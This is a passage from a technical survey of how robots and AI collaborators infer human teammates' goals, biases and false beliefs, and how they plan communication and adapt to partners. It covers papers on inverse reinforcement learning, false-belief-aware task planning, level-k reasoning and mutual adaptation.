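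With a correct model of a person's bias, the computer could even use the bias to help infer their goal. In 20 small random tasks, every kind of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses revealed more about the goal, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. Chan and colleagues found the same in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic, who had one of four sets of preferences. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the computer typically gave the true preferences a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. This rose to 44% when the driver planned five steps ahead and 50% for three steps (all converted here from average log scores). The far-sighted driver merged in the same way whatever their preferences, while the short-sighted ones left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. To benefit from this difference, the computer needed to know exactly how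 far ahead the driver planned.

No human model is perfect, so designers need to know whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it may not. For any task with continuous actions and any set of observations, they can construct a person who differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes, yet whose inferred goal is wrong by more than half the largest possible squared error. In their example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1 and prefers low numbers, but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The robot sees them pick 1 and infers that they like high numbers. The construction is contrived, since the person overvalues exactly the actions the robot observed.

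Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. Let $\theta^*$ be the number or numbers that describe the true goal, $\tilde\theta$ the robot's estimate, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the model of it. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

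The right-hand side is the average gap between the person's action probabilities and the model's, over the situations the person visits, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the gap halves the upper bound on the error. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising that reward further never makes the action attractive again. Natural behaviour can violate this condition. Hong and colleagues give a nine-square grid in which going up is best when the reward is low or high but not in between.

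In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the error in the inferred goal shrank as the robot's model of the human became more accurate. They simulated short-sighted people, people with a wrong idea of the physics and people still learning the task. They also recorded ten people steering a simulated lunar lander, many of whom crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a network to copy them. The robot's estimate of where the landing pad was improved steadily as they mixed more of this network into its human model. These results are encouraging but narrow, because each experiment inferred only a single number. Mixing in the correct model also guarantees that the robot's model improves in the right direction, which a designer guessing at biases cannot count on. Hong and colleagues also set aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe by assuming that only one goal fits the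 data best.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic, and conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites their earlier result that the Boltzmann model leads to the right plan only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. So a teammate who goes to the wrong shelf six times in ten out of habit will seem to want what is there. Mistakes about which options the person had can also be catastrophic, according to work discussed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). For example, someone who has never noticed a new cupboard will appear to have rejected it.

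The choice of human model also affects how much help people get. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants to help with building, using eight different human models, and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with models of rational or nearly rational people did worst. All the people in this comparison were simulated.

### Learning the biases from data

If any assumption about biases may be wrong, a designer might prefer to learn the biases instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. Once the network has learned to plan as the person does, a designer can search for the rewards that would lead it to produce the observed behaviour.

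Shah and colleagues tested a neural network that infers rewards from behaviour, using 8,000 policies from simulated people on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some of these people gave in to nearby temptations, some planned only a short way ahead and some misjudged the risk of slipping. In one version, the network first saw 7,000 policies together with the true rewards, then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. In another, it never saw the true rewards but started as a copy of a perfect planner. The researchers scored each version by planning with the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned.

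| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies. Yet the version that recovered almost nothing of the goals predicted actions best, so a designer who compared the versions only on their predictions would have chosen it. On grids with rearranged walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 62.0% for the version that was given some of the rewards.

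Learning also introduced errors. Shah and colleagues compared their learned versions with an exact planning calculation that assumed a perfect planner. When the simulated person did plan perfectly, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the learned versions about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed what it gained by adapting. Their full results are more mixed. The exact calculation did better for every simulated person who chose without noise, biased or not, but its score fell to 8.7% for one who was Boltzmann-rational and had no other bias.

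Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The network was given only gestures towards the goal, in which the arm never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the gestures ended no closer to the goal than they started.

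This took 1,280 practice tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. In a harder test of the same pick-and-place job, the demonstrator circled the wrong spot, and cutting the data to 80 tasks with 100 labels each reduced the result from 78% to 2%. The method also works only if people behave the same way in use as in training. A kitchen robot trained with rested cooks could not be relied on when the cooks are tired at the end of a long shift.

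### Narrowing down the explanations

The most common remedy is to allow only a few kinds of limit in the model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for example, attributes biases to limited attention. Chan and colleagues' results support this approach when the kinds of limit allowed are roughly right. Even then, the observer may be unsure how strong a limit is. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, two forgetting rates stayed plausible for a time. People also change as they practise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who infers what a person wants while that person is still learning the task. It proves that some methods succeed under certain assumptions about how the person improves, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

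Watching a person whose goal is known removes one unknown. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, so the researchers could use the direction of each serve to infer what the players believed about their chances. In the bowl example, the collaborator could instead make the teammate's belief known by watching them choose while both shelves are in plain view, so that $b=1$. A teammate who then picks the right shelf 99% of the time must have been only 60% sure before, while one who picks it 78% of the time must have been 90% sure. If the task's scoring also fixes $v$ at 10, the collaborator can tell the careless teammate from the one who cares little about bowls.

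This works only if $\beta$ and $v$ are the same in both situations. Rawat and Rust report a similar theorem, that two sufficiently different environments reveal a person's rewards up to a constant, but it also assumes we know how the person chooses. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, because people may have different rules of thumb for different tasks.

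The collaborator can also ask questions, such as "Where are the bowls?" to test for a false belief or "Are you making soup?" to test for a change of goal. Answers are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them in principle, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the order of questions can change what people say they value. Still, assuming that a teammate answers a simple factual question honestly is much safer than assuming a complete theory of their biases. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for gaps in what a person has shown it, using how much each feature of a movement varies across demonstrations by simulated people who care about that feature and by others who ignore it. Those simulated people are Boltzmann-rational, so the robot could mistake a consistent human habit for a preference and never ask about it.

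When asking is impractical, the collaborator can choose an action that does reasonably well under several explanations. Suppose remarking "the bowls are on the right" saves a misinformed teammate 20 seconds but distracts one who wants sandwiches for 2 seconds. Fetching a bowl saves the misinformed teammate 25 seconds but delays the one who wants sandwiches by 15. If both explanations are equally likely, the remark saves 9 seconds on average and fetching saves 5. Fetching is better only when the collaborator is more than 72% sure that the teammate is misinformed. The remark also helps the collaborator tell which explanation is right, because a misinformed teammate will probably turn round. However, no such compromise is safe under every conceivable goal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the collaborator does, its loss under some goal is at least half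 the worst possible loss.

Some robots choose actions partly to find out a person's goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, a robot and a person gather the ingredients and utensils that a salad and a stew have in common. The robot then picks an action that is unlikely to do harm if its guess about the goal is wrong and that leads the person to a revealing choice, such as whether to put the kale in the pan or the bowl. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) applies the idea to people who switch goals halfway through a task. Its robot has a complete list of possible goals, and both partners can see everything at all times, so a surprising move can come from a new goal but never from a false belief.

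The teammate can also help the robot infer their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies tasks in which ordinary goal inference cannot determine the goal because several actions serve the task equally well. If the person deliberately chooses the action that indicates their goal, and the robot expects them to, the robot can identify the goal from that one action. The method worked in a simple block-building example, but it depends on a teammate who knows what the robot needs to learn.

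## Planning when a teammate's picture of the task is wrong

A collaborator that concludes a false belief is the most likely explanation for its teammate's behaviour must still decide whether to intervene. The teammate may discover the truth without help, or the mistake may not affect the task. The collaborator can check whether either is likely by planning with two belief states. It predicts the teammate's actions from what the teammate believes, and the results of those actions from what is true.

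Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, built a planner that accounts for a teammate's mistaken picture of the task, using the example of a robot and a person cooking pasta together. The robot has to turn on the stove and salt the water. The person has to fetch the pasta, which may be in the next room, and pour it into the pot once the stove is on and the water is salted. The difficulty arises when the robot does its part while the person is out of the room.

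### A plan that branches on the teammate's choices

The planner represents the work as a *hierarchical task network*, which breaks a large task such as "cook pasta" into smaller ones until only single actions remain. The robot and the person each have their own hierarchy, belief state and list of possible actions. A designer writes both hierarchies by hand.

The robot can only predict what the person will do, so on the person's turn the planner breaks down their remaining tasks according to what they believe and adds a branch for every action they might take next. If the person could either salt the water straight away or fetch the pasta first, the plan splits in two. The finished plan is a tree in which every path must end with the task complete, so the robot has a response ready for each choice the designer foresaw.

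### What the teammate will see on returning

An earlier version of the planner assumed that both partners instantly learn of everything either of them does. Favier and colleagues instead have the designer divide the environment into places, such as the kitchen and the next room, and label each fact as observable or inferable. For example, whether the stove is on is observable to anyone in the kitchen. Whether the water has been salted is inferable, because people can't see the salt and know about it only if they added it, watched someone add it or heard about it.

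The person's beliefs can change in four ways. They learn the effects of their own actions and of any action the robot takes while they are in the same place. They also see the current value of every fact observable where they are, and they learn whatever the robot tells them. Otherwise, their beliefs stay the same. These rules are cruder than methods that estimate beliefs from sight and gaze, because they consider which room the person is in rather than what is in their field of view. However, the planner applies them to actions nobody has taken yet, so the robot can foresee a false belief before causing it.

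| Moment | True state | What the teammate believes |
|---|---|---|
| The teammate leaves | Stove off, no salt | Stove off, no salt |
| The robot has done its part | Stove on, salt in the water | Stove off, no salt |
| The teammate returns | Stove on, salt in the water | Stove on, no salt |

In the 2022 task, only the robot can add salt. The returning teammate waits for the robot to add it, not knowing that it already has. The robot has nothing left to do, and the pasta never goes in. In *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023) let either partner add salt, so the returning teammate may salt the water a second time.

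### Which false beliefs need correcting

In the 2023 task, the robot also has to clean the counter, a job separate from the shared cooking. If it does this while the teammate is away, and the clean counter is not obvious at a glance, the teammate returns with a false belief about the counter as well as one about the cooking. Only the belief about the cooking can lead the teammate to spoil the pasta.

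To tell them apart, the planner compares what the teammate would do next with and without the false beliefs. Let $N(b)$ be the set of actions it predicts for someone with belief state $b$, and let $b^H$ and $b^R$ be the belief states of the human and the robot. The teammate has a *relevant* false belief if

$$N(b^H)\neq N(b^R)$$

or if the same action would have different effects under the two belief states. Someone who knows about the salt will pour in the pasta, whereas someone who doesn't may add more salt, so this false belief is relevant. The state of the counter makes no difference to the teammate's next action, so the robot does not mention it.

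The planner then looks for the fewest facts the robot needs to communicate. It lists every fact on which the two belief states differ and tries correcting them one at a time. If no single correction is enough, it tries pairs, then threes, and stops as soon as the remaining false beliefs are irrelevant. In the kitchen, mentioning the salt would prevent the second salting, but mentioning the counter would not. The robot therefore mentions only the salt, after the teammate has come back and before they reach for it. Ten false beliefs would give 1,023 possible combinations of facts, but the search ends early if correcting one or two is enough.

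The planner sometimes makes the robot say too much. It cannot represent someone noticing that an object is missing, so in its model a person who wrongly believes the pasta is in the kitchen still believes it while standing there. The robot may then tell them something they can see for themselves. The test for relevance also ignores how much harm a mistake would do, so a false belief that sends the teammate to the second-nearest spoon counts as much as one that spoils the meal. Favier and colleagues leave the weighing of good and bad effects to future work.

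### When speaking is worth the interruption

Speaking to a teammate takes up their attention. *GOMA* (2024) cites earlier research in which too much communication worsened team performance. A planner could therefore compare the harm an interruption would do with the harm it is likely to prevent.

Suppose that salting the water twice loses 10 points, an interruption loses 2, and $p$ is the probability that the teammate will add salt if the robot stays silent. Silence then loses $10p$ points on average, while speaking always loses 2. The two options are equally good at $p=0.2$, and the robot should speak if $p$ is any higher. For example, it should speak if $p$ is 0.7, because silence would lose 7 points on average, but not if $p$ is 0.1, because silence would lose only 1.

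The robot needs to predict what the teammate will do as well as what they know, because a teammate with a false belief may not act on it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the teammate doesn't know about the salt. If people who don't know would add salt seven times out of eight, $p$ is 0.8 × 0.875, or 0.7. If they would add it only one time in eight, perhaps because the robot usually does the salting, $p$ is 0.8 × 0.125, or 0.1.

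The calculation also assumes that the message works. If it prevents the mistake with probability $q$, the robot should speak only when

$$p\,q\,L>c$$

where $L$ is the loss from the mistake and $c$ the cost of the interruption. At $q=0.5$, the threshold for $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Favier and colleagues' planner in effect sets $q$ to 1, because the modelled person instantly believes whatever the robot tells them. Real people may not. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a robot that could choose between working and speaking. Many participants doubted its explanations of why it was behaving as it was, and commands about what to do worked better.

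An assistant can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a language-model assistant that estimates how much a user's answer would improve the result, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares this with acting straight away. In the pasta task, asking whether the teammate knows about the salt would interrupt them as much as telling them. Questions are more useful when the robot itself is missing a fact, such as what the teammate wants to cook.

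### Waiting, acting in view and taking over

The robot can also avoid creating the false belief. Favier and colleagues added this option to the 2023 planner. When a relevant false belief comes from an action the person did not see, the planner traces the plan back to that action and builds another branch in which the robot postpones it. The robot turns on the stove, waits for the teammate to return with the pasta, and then salts the water in front of them. Waiting does little harm if the robot has something else to do in the meantime, but it is a poor choice if it delays the meal. In their tests, Favier and colleagues kept the delayed branch only if the person did not have to wait.

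A robot that cannot wait may be able to work where its teammate will notice. Hsu, Defranco and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, studied this in a version of Overcooked-AI in which the team cooks steak. While the person chops, the robot washes plates and tends the grill. The robot models the person as having a 120-degree field of view and noticing an object only after it has stayed in view for three time steps.

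For each move the robot could make, the planner simulates short random continuations and checks whether any would change what the person knows. It then estimates how quickly the team could finish from there. The planner penalizes every step, so the robot makes a detour only if the predicted savings exceed the extra steps. In one kitchen, the robot walked beside the person for three steps so that they could see the onion it was carrying. In another, it let the person pass before picking up a plate, so that they would not go looking for the plate later.

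Hsu and colleagues simulated human-robot teams in six kitchens. Teams needed 152 actions on average when the robot allowed for the person's limited vision, compared with 165 when it assumed that the person could see everything. They then tested both robots with 27 people in two kitchens. In a ∩-shaped kitchen, the robot that allowed for limited vision left people with fewer false beliefs (p = 0.015), and they had to interrupt or correct their actions less often (p = 0.012). In a kitchen with a central island, neither difference was significant, probably because people could easily see most of the room from the island. Participants chose what to do next, but the computer walked them there by the shortest path, which made their movements easier to predict than they would be in a real kitchen. Some participants found the robot's movements inefficient or confusing, so a detour meant to inform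 people can confuse them instead.

Taking over a teammate's next step makes sense when explaining would take longer than doing it. In *MindHelper*, a set of simulated household tasks, David looks for an apple in the wrong place. The robot should stay silent while his false belief does no harm. Once the belief stops him from finding the apple, the robot should take it from the refrigerator and hand it to him. This also corrects David's belief, but taking over doesn't always correct a teammate's mistake. If the robot in the pasta task poured in the pasta for its teammate, the teammate would still not know about the salt and might add some later. The teammate might also have preferred to pour the pasta.

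Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *MindHelper* that models were bad at timing this help. When someone needed help, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 stepped in at the right time in 10.6% of episodes and completed 3.8% of tasks. MindClaw, which Zhang and colleagues designed for this purpose, reached 35.7% and 14.4%. Both stayed silent in more than 99% of the episodes in which nobody needed help, but a model can score well on this measure by never acting. One of the other models did this and scored 100%.

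MindClaw keeps one table of where objects are and another of where each person thinks those objects are. Without these tables, it completed no tasks. Newer models may do better than GPT-5.4, although a stronger model made little difference within MindClaw. The component that decides when to update beliefs, reason or act was right 89.7% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 88.8% with the much smaller Qwen3-4B. All the people in these tests were simulated.

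### When the teammate is unsure

The pasta planner assumes the returning teammate is certain the water has no salt in it. Someone who has left a robot in charge of the pot is more likely to wonder whether it has added any. Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, represent this doubt as a set of possible worlds. Each world is a complete description of how things might be, and the person cannot yet tell which is real. Their planner builds the set from what the person would expect the robot to do while they are apart.

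In the main example, a robot and a person sort cubes into two opaque boxes, and cubes from different tables must go into different boxes. The robot stands at the main table with a red cube, and the person goes to another table to fetch a white one. While the person is away, the robot puts the red cube in box 1. For all the person knows, the red cube could be on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2, which makes four possible worlds. When they return, they see that it is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, so two worlds remain.

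The planner assumes that people act only if their next action is possible in every remaining world. Two worlds remain, and putting the white cube in box 2 is allowed in only one of them. The person can ask the robot, or the robot can volunteer that box 2 is empty. Either way, one world remains and the person can continue. If the boxes are transparent, the person can see where the red cube is and neither has to speak.

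The robot can also use a visible action to reveal an earlier, hidden one. Suppose the main table also had a yellow cube. The robot could hold on to it until the person returns, then put it in box 1. Both of the robot's cubes have to go into the same box, so the person can infer that the red cube is already there.

By contrast, the 2023 planner would have the robot speak as soon as the person came back, because it assumes that they might put the white cube in box 1 because of an outdated belief. If the person can instead be modelled as unsure, the robot can also wait for a question or show the answer. However, the planner does not attach probabilities to the worlds. It can identify a fact that the person is unsure about, but does not distinguish a 0.7 chance of a mistake from a 0.1 chance, so a designer who wanted to weigh the downside of speaking would have to add the probabilities.

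### How the planners performed

Favier and colleagues compared the 2022 planner with its predecessor on the pasta task and on a task in which the partners fill boxes with balls. Each task had 512 starting situations, and in 87.5% of them the person began with at least one false belief. The new planner always found a plan that would complete the task, while the old one did in 21.8% of cases. In about four fifths of the old planner's failures, the plan included an impossible action, such as picking up pasta that was no longer there. In the remaining failures, both partners ended up waiting. About 62% of the new planner's plans included a message from the robot, so in many cases the person could see what they needed to know or had no false belief that mattered.

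The old planner was bound to do badly in this comparison because it could handle false beliefs only if a designer wrote special rules for them, though it always succeeded when the two belief states matched at the start. The 2023 tests added a car-maintenance task, bringing the total to 1,536 problems, and gave a similar result. The old planner solved 18.7% of the problems and the new one solved all of them. With speech alone, 72.6% of plans included a message. Letting the robot postpone actions reduced this only to 68.1%, partly because most of the problems began with false beliefs that no delay could prevent.

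Shekhar and colleagues tested the 2024 planner on nine problems but did not compare it with another planner. It took about 9 seconds to plan for two cubes and transparent boxes when the robot could take at most two actions while the person was away. With three cubes, opaque boxes and at most four actions, it took about three and a half hours. The number of possible worlds grows quickly with the length of the absence. A robot with three options at each step has 9 possible sequences of actions over two steps and 81 over four. The planner therefore suits short absences and tasks that a robot can plan in advance.

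None of these tests involved people. A plan counted as successful if it worked for a person who behaved exactly as the hand-written human model predicted. The model assumed that people notice every observable fact in a room and never forget one. The planners also made the partners take turns, although the 2024 version could afterwards pair up their actions for periods when they were apart. The robot always knew the true state, including the results of anything the person did out of its sight.

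### Relaxing the assumptions

Later systems drop some of these assumptions. In *A Model of Concurrent and Compliant Human-Robot Joint Action*, Favier and Alami (2024) let both partners act at the same time, with the robot adapting to whatever the person chooses to do. In a study with an interactive simulator, people liked this robot significantly more than one that imposed its decisions on them. The study did not test how the robot handles people's false beliefs. *Reasoning on Human Beliefs and Decisions and Integrating their Anticipation*, a 2026 talk on this series of planners, still treats adapting to people's choices and handling their false beliefs as separate topics. Hsu and colleagues combine them in a robot that moves at the same time as the person and tracks what the person has seen, but it still relies on a fixed human model and complete knowledge of the kitchen.

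*HINT-Plan* (2026) uses a vision-language model to infer the person's intentions instead of relying on handwritten ones. The model uses recent images, a map of the scene and the robot's task to estimate what the person means to do and which objects they will need. A conventional planner then treats the person as a second agent with their own goals, and the system checks the plan before the robot carries it out.

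Kolb and colleagues sent a robot through an untidy house, where it had to work out the true state from a camera. A robot like this can have a mistaken map, and may then "correct" a teammate who was right. In the kitchen, if the robot wrongly said that the water was already salted, the pasta would go unsalted. The robot should therefore also consider its own uncertainty when deciding whether to speak.

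MindClaw drops several of the assumptions. It monitors events as they happen, builds its own record of the facts, and uses language models to judge what people want and whether they need help. It completed 14.4% of its tasks, whereas the planners of 2022 and 2023 found a valid plan every time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that much of the planners' success depends on information their designers supplied in advance.

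## Teammates who form beliefs about the AI and adapt to it

A teammate who watches the robot salt the water learns that the water is salted, and also learns something about the robot. If the robot has salted the water three times in a row, the teammate may stop adding salt themselves. A model of the teammate fitted to their earlier behaviour would then wrongly predict that they will add some, because the robot's own actions changed what they do.

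*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) describes an autonomous car that merges in front of a human driver because its model predicts that the driver will slow down. The first few times, the driver does. Later, the driver speeds up to pass the car or close the gap. In the researchers' early studies, people learned within 12 encounters to disregard robots whose model of humans stayed fixed.

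Two partners who are both willing to adapt can also fail to coordinate. Suppose the teammate is making soup and the robot a salad. If each switches to the other's dish at the same time, they are still making different dishes, and they may keep swapping. As Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues point out in *NestRL* (2026), a robot that treats the person as fixed can cause such shifts without foreseeing them, and the team may never settle on one way of working.

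### Levels of reasoning about a partner

*Level-k reasoning*, a framework from economics, describes how many steps people take in reasoning about each other. A level-0 player considers only the task. A level-1 player assumes the partner is at level 0 and responds accordingly, and a level-2 player assumes the partner is at level 1.

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and a robot who must put out a fire using both a hydrant and an extinguisher. They can see each other but cannot talk. Suppose the person is 3 steps from the hydrant and 5 from the extinguisher, while the robot is 4 steps from the hydrant and 9 from the extinguisher.

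At level 0, the robot and the person both go to the nearer tool, the hydrant. A level-1 robot expects the person to take the hydrant, so it makes the nine-step trip to the extinguisher. A level-2 robot expects the person to watch it and respond. It sets off for the hydrant, the person sees this and goes for the extinguisher, and the team is ready after about five steps. But if the person is at level 0, the level-2 robot and the person both end up at the hydrant. The robot does best by reasoning one level above its teammate.

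An *interactive POMDP* formalizes this by adding a model of the partner to the hidden state. At level 2, the robot is uncertain about the kitchen and about which kind of level-1 person it is working with, and that person has beliefs about the robot. Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. Researchers usually stop at level 2, partly because people do not seem to reason much deeper about each other.

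### What people infer about the AI's goal

Yu and colleagues wanted level-0 players who make the mistakes that real people make, so they trained a network to copy the recorded moves of 190 people in a grid game. On new players, it predicted 79% of moves, compared with 45% for the assumption that people take the shortest path. Their level-1 teammate expects the AI to move the way this network does. After watching the moves $a_1,\dots,a_t$ in positions $s_1,\dots,s_t$, the teammate believes that the AI is pursuing goal $g$ with probability

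$$B(g)\;\propto\;\lambda(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid s_i,g)$$

Here $\lambda(g)$ is the teammate's belief before the first move, and $\pi$ is the network's probability for each move given that goal. Suppose the person by the fire thinks that someone going for the hydrant would make the robot's first move 80% of the time, and someone going for the extinguisher would make it 30% of the time. If they start from even odds, their probability that the hydrant is the goal rises to 73% after one such move and 88% after two.

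Yu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a collaborator with simulated teammates who update their beliefs this way and act on them. The collaborator can therefore learn which early moves will lead the teammate to the matching goal.

In the main experiment, each player could reach one star and one triangle on an 8-by-8 grid. The team scored if both players reached the same shape without colliding, and nobody told them which shape to choose. Yu and colleagues recruited 400 people online and paired each with one of five collaborators for 30 games. The collaborator that accounted for people's beliefs scored significantly higher than the other four, including one trained with the network that copied human moves (p < 0.0001). An experiment with 300 people on a smaller grid produced the same ranking.

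The belief model was less successful at predicting what people thought. In a separate test, 200 people watched an agent's path and guessed which of two goals it was heading for. They were right 59% of the time. The model matched their guesses 58% of the time, and a version that expected optimal movement matched 50%. Because the guesses were so noisy, the gain in teamwork may come less from predicting individual beliefs than from moving in a way that makes the goal easier to guess. In one layout, the collaborator moved up at once, towards the star, and 10 of 12 people also went to the star. A collaborator trained by self-play moved down, which suited either goal, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the same shape as the collaborator. In another layout, where most collaborators waited for the person to choose first, the belief model gave no advantage.

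In simulations with people who inferred the AI's goal, the belief-based collaborator scored higher than the one trained on copied behaviour (0.77 against 0.66). It scored lower when the simulated people ignored their partner (0.58 against 0.63), and the gap was wider in the smaller grid (0.46 against 0.76). Yu and colleagues also assume that people keep interpreting the AI in the same way, although this may change as they get used to working with it.

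### Guiding a teammate or giving way

Unlike the players in the grid game, who had no strong reason to prefer stars to triangles, a teammate at work often has a preference, and the collaborator may know of a better option. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) studied a robot and a person carrying a table out of a room. The robot should face the door so that its sensors can detect the exit, but the person does not know this and may want to turn the table the other way. If they turn in opposite directions, the table does not move.

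Their *bounded-memory adaptation model* applies Simon's idea of bounded rationality to how people adjust to a partner. The person looks back over the last $k$ steps and works out which way the robot has mostly been turning the table. They switch to the robot's way with probability $\alpha$, their *adaptability*, and otherwise keep to their own. The model limits how far back people look, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' model individual memories fade.

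The robot cannot observe $\alpha$, so it assigns a probability to each of the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If these probabilities start out equal, the robot expects the person to switch with probability 50%. It learns nothing about $\alpha$ from the first disagreement, because the person has had no earlier steps to react to. If the person then insists, the five probabilities become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the chance of a switch at the next step falls to 25%. If they insist again, it falls to 17%.

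Suppose the better way of carrying the table is worth 10 points, the other is worth 7, and each blocked step loses 1. If the robot tries once more before giving way, it gains 3 points if the person switches and loses 1 if they do not. On average, trying again gains 1 point when the chance of a switch is 50%, gains nothing at 25%, and loses a third of a point at 17%. A robot that looked only one step ahead would therefore give way after the person had insisted twice. The robot in the study uses a POMDP planner, which looks further ahead.

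In a pilot with 30 people, the robot used $k=1$, assuming that people react only to the previous step. In 23% of cases, the two partners switched to each other's way at the same time. When the person then went back to their original way, which the robot had just adopted, the robot wrongly concluded that they were adapting to it. With $k=3$, it could recognize that they had returned to their own preference, but the planning problem grows exponentially with $k$.

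Nikolaidis and colleagues then compared three robots, using data from 69 people who clicked buttons and watched videos of the table turning. The instructions encouraged people to prefer the worse way of turning it, and the analysis left out anyone who chose the better way at the start. One robot always insisted on the better way, so everyone eventually had to follow it. Another swapped roles with the person to learn their preference, and the third used the adaptation model.

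With the adaptive robot, 13 of 23 people (57%) changed to the better way, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) with the robot that learned their preference (p = 0.036). The preference-learning robot was designed to follow people, so the comparison shows how many will accept guidance, not that the adaptive robot is unusually persuasive. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted (p = 0.048), but they were no more satisfied with it and did not think the collaboration was better. The trust result is weak because it is so close to the 5% threshold and is one of three ratings, though the comments fit it. People who would not change called the insistent robot "stubborn", while those with the adaptive robot wrote that it "understood which way I wanted to go".

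### Partners who change strategy

The table robot is given both ways of doing the task beforehand. In a more complicated task, a collaborator has to recognise a stranger's strategy from their moves and notice when it changes. *TALENTS*, described in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), groups recordings of simulated *Overcooked* players by strategy. During a game, it predicts the partner's next action under each strategy and gives more weight to the strategies that predict well. After every step, it also moves the weights slightly back towards equal.

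This share lets the collaborator revise a confident belief about its partner. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that its partner always fetches onions, but the partner starts washing plates. If each new move is nine times as likely from a plate washer as from an onion fetcher, ordinary updating gives only an 8% probability that the partner is a plate washer after two moves. If the collaborator redistributes a tenth of the weight at each step, the probability is 82%. When the researchers swapped one simulated partner for another halfway through a game, a version without redistribution failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

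In a study with 119 participants, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other collaborators, although TALENTS was trained without human data. Participants also trusted TALENTS more than one of those two collaborators. The researchers had slowed all three collaborators to human speed. In simulation, TALENTS did worse than a simpler method in the layout where neither cook can finish a dish alone.

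Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train a specialist for each type of partner and choose which one to use by inferring what the partner intends to do next. With simulated partners, this matched or beat a single all-round collaborator in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the players had a limited view. *CooT* (2025) adapts by taking earlier games with the partner as input. When its simulated partner was suddenly replaced, it took 3.67 games on average to return to its usual score with the new partner.

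These collaborators follow a partner's changes but do not plan for the changes they cause. NestRL trains a collaborator to do so. It first trains level-1 partners to adapt to fixed level-0 players, then freezes those partners and trains the collaborator with them. In a version of *Overcooked* where two cooks must agree on one of three recipes without talking, five existing methods succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners, but only 35% to 56% of the time with partners who adapted. Retraining these methods with adaptive partners raised the lower success rates to between 68% and 92%, so most of the benefit comes from the training rather than from a particular network.

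In a study with 25 people, the NestRL collaborator completed 79.6% of deliveries, compared with 52.0% for the strongest existing method (p = 0.024). Its results improved over the five games of a round, while the other method's stayed about the same. People also rated it as more adaptive. In simulation, however, it chose a recipe first in about 80% of games, and the partner usually followed. A collaborator that commits early may seem adaptive simply because the team stops getting stuck.

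The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found only seven studies in which the person and the AI adapted to each other, and almost none that measured whether this improved teamwork over time.

### When the teammate can override the AI

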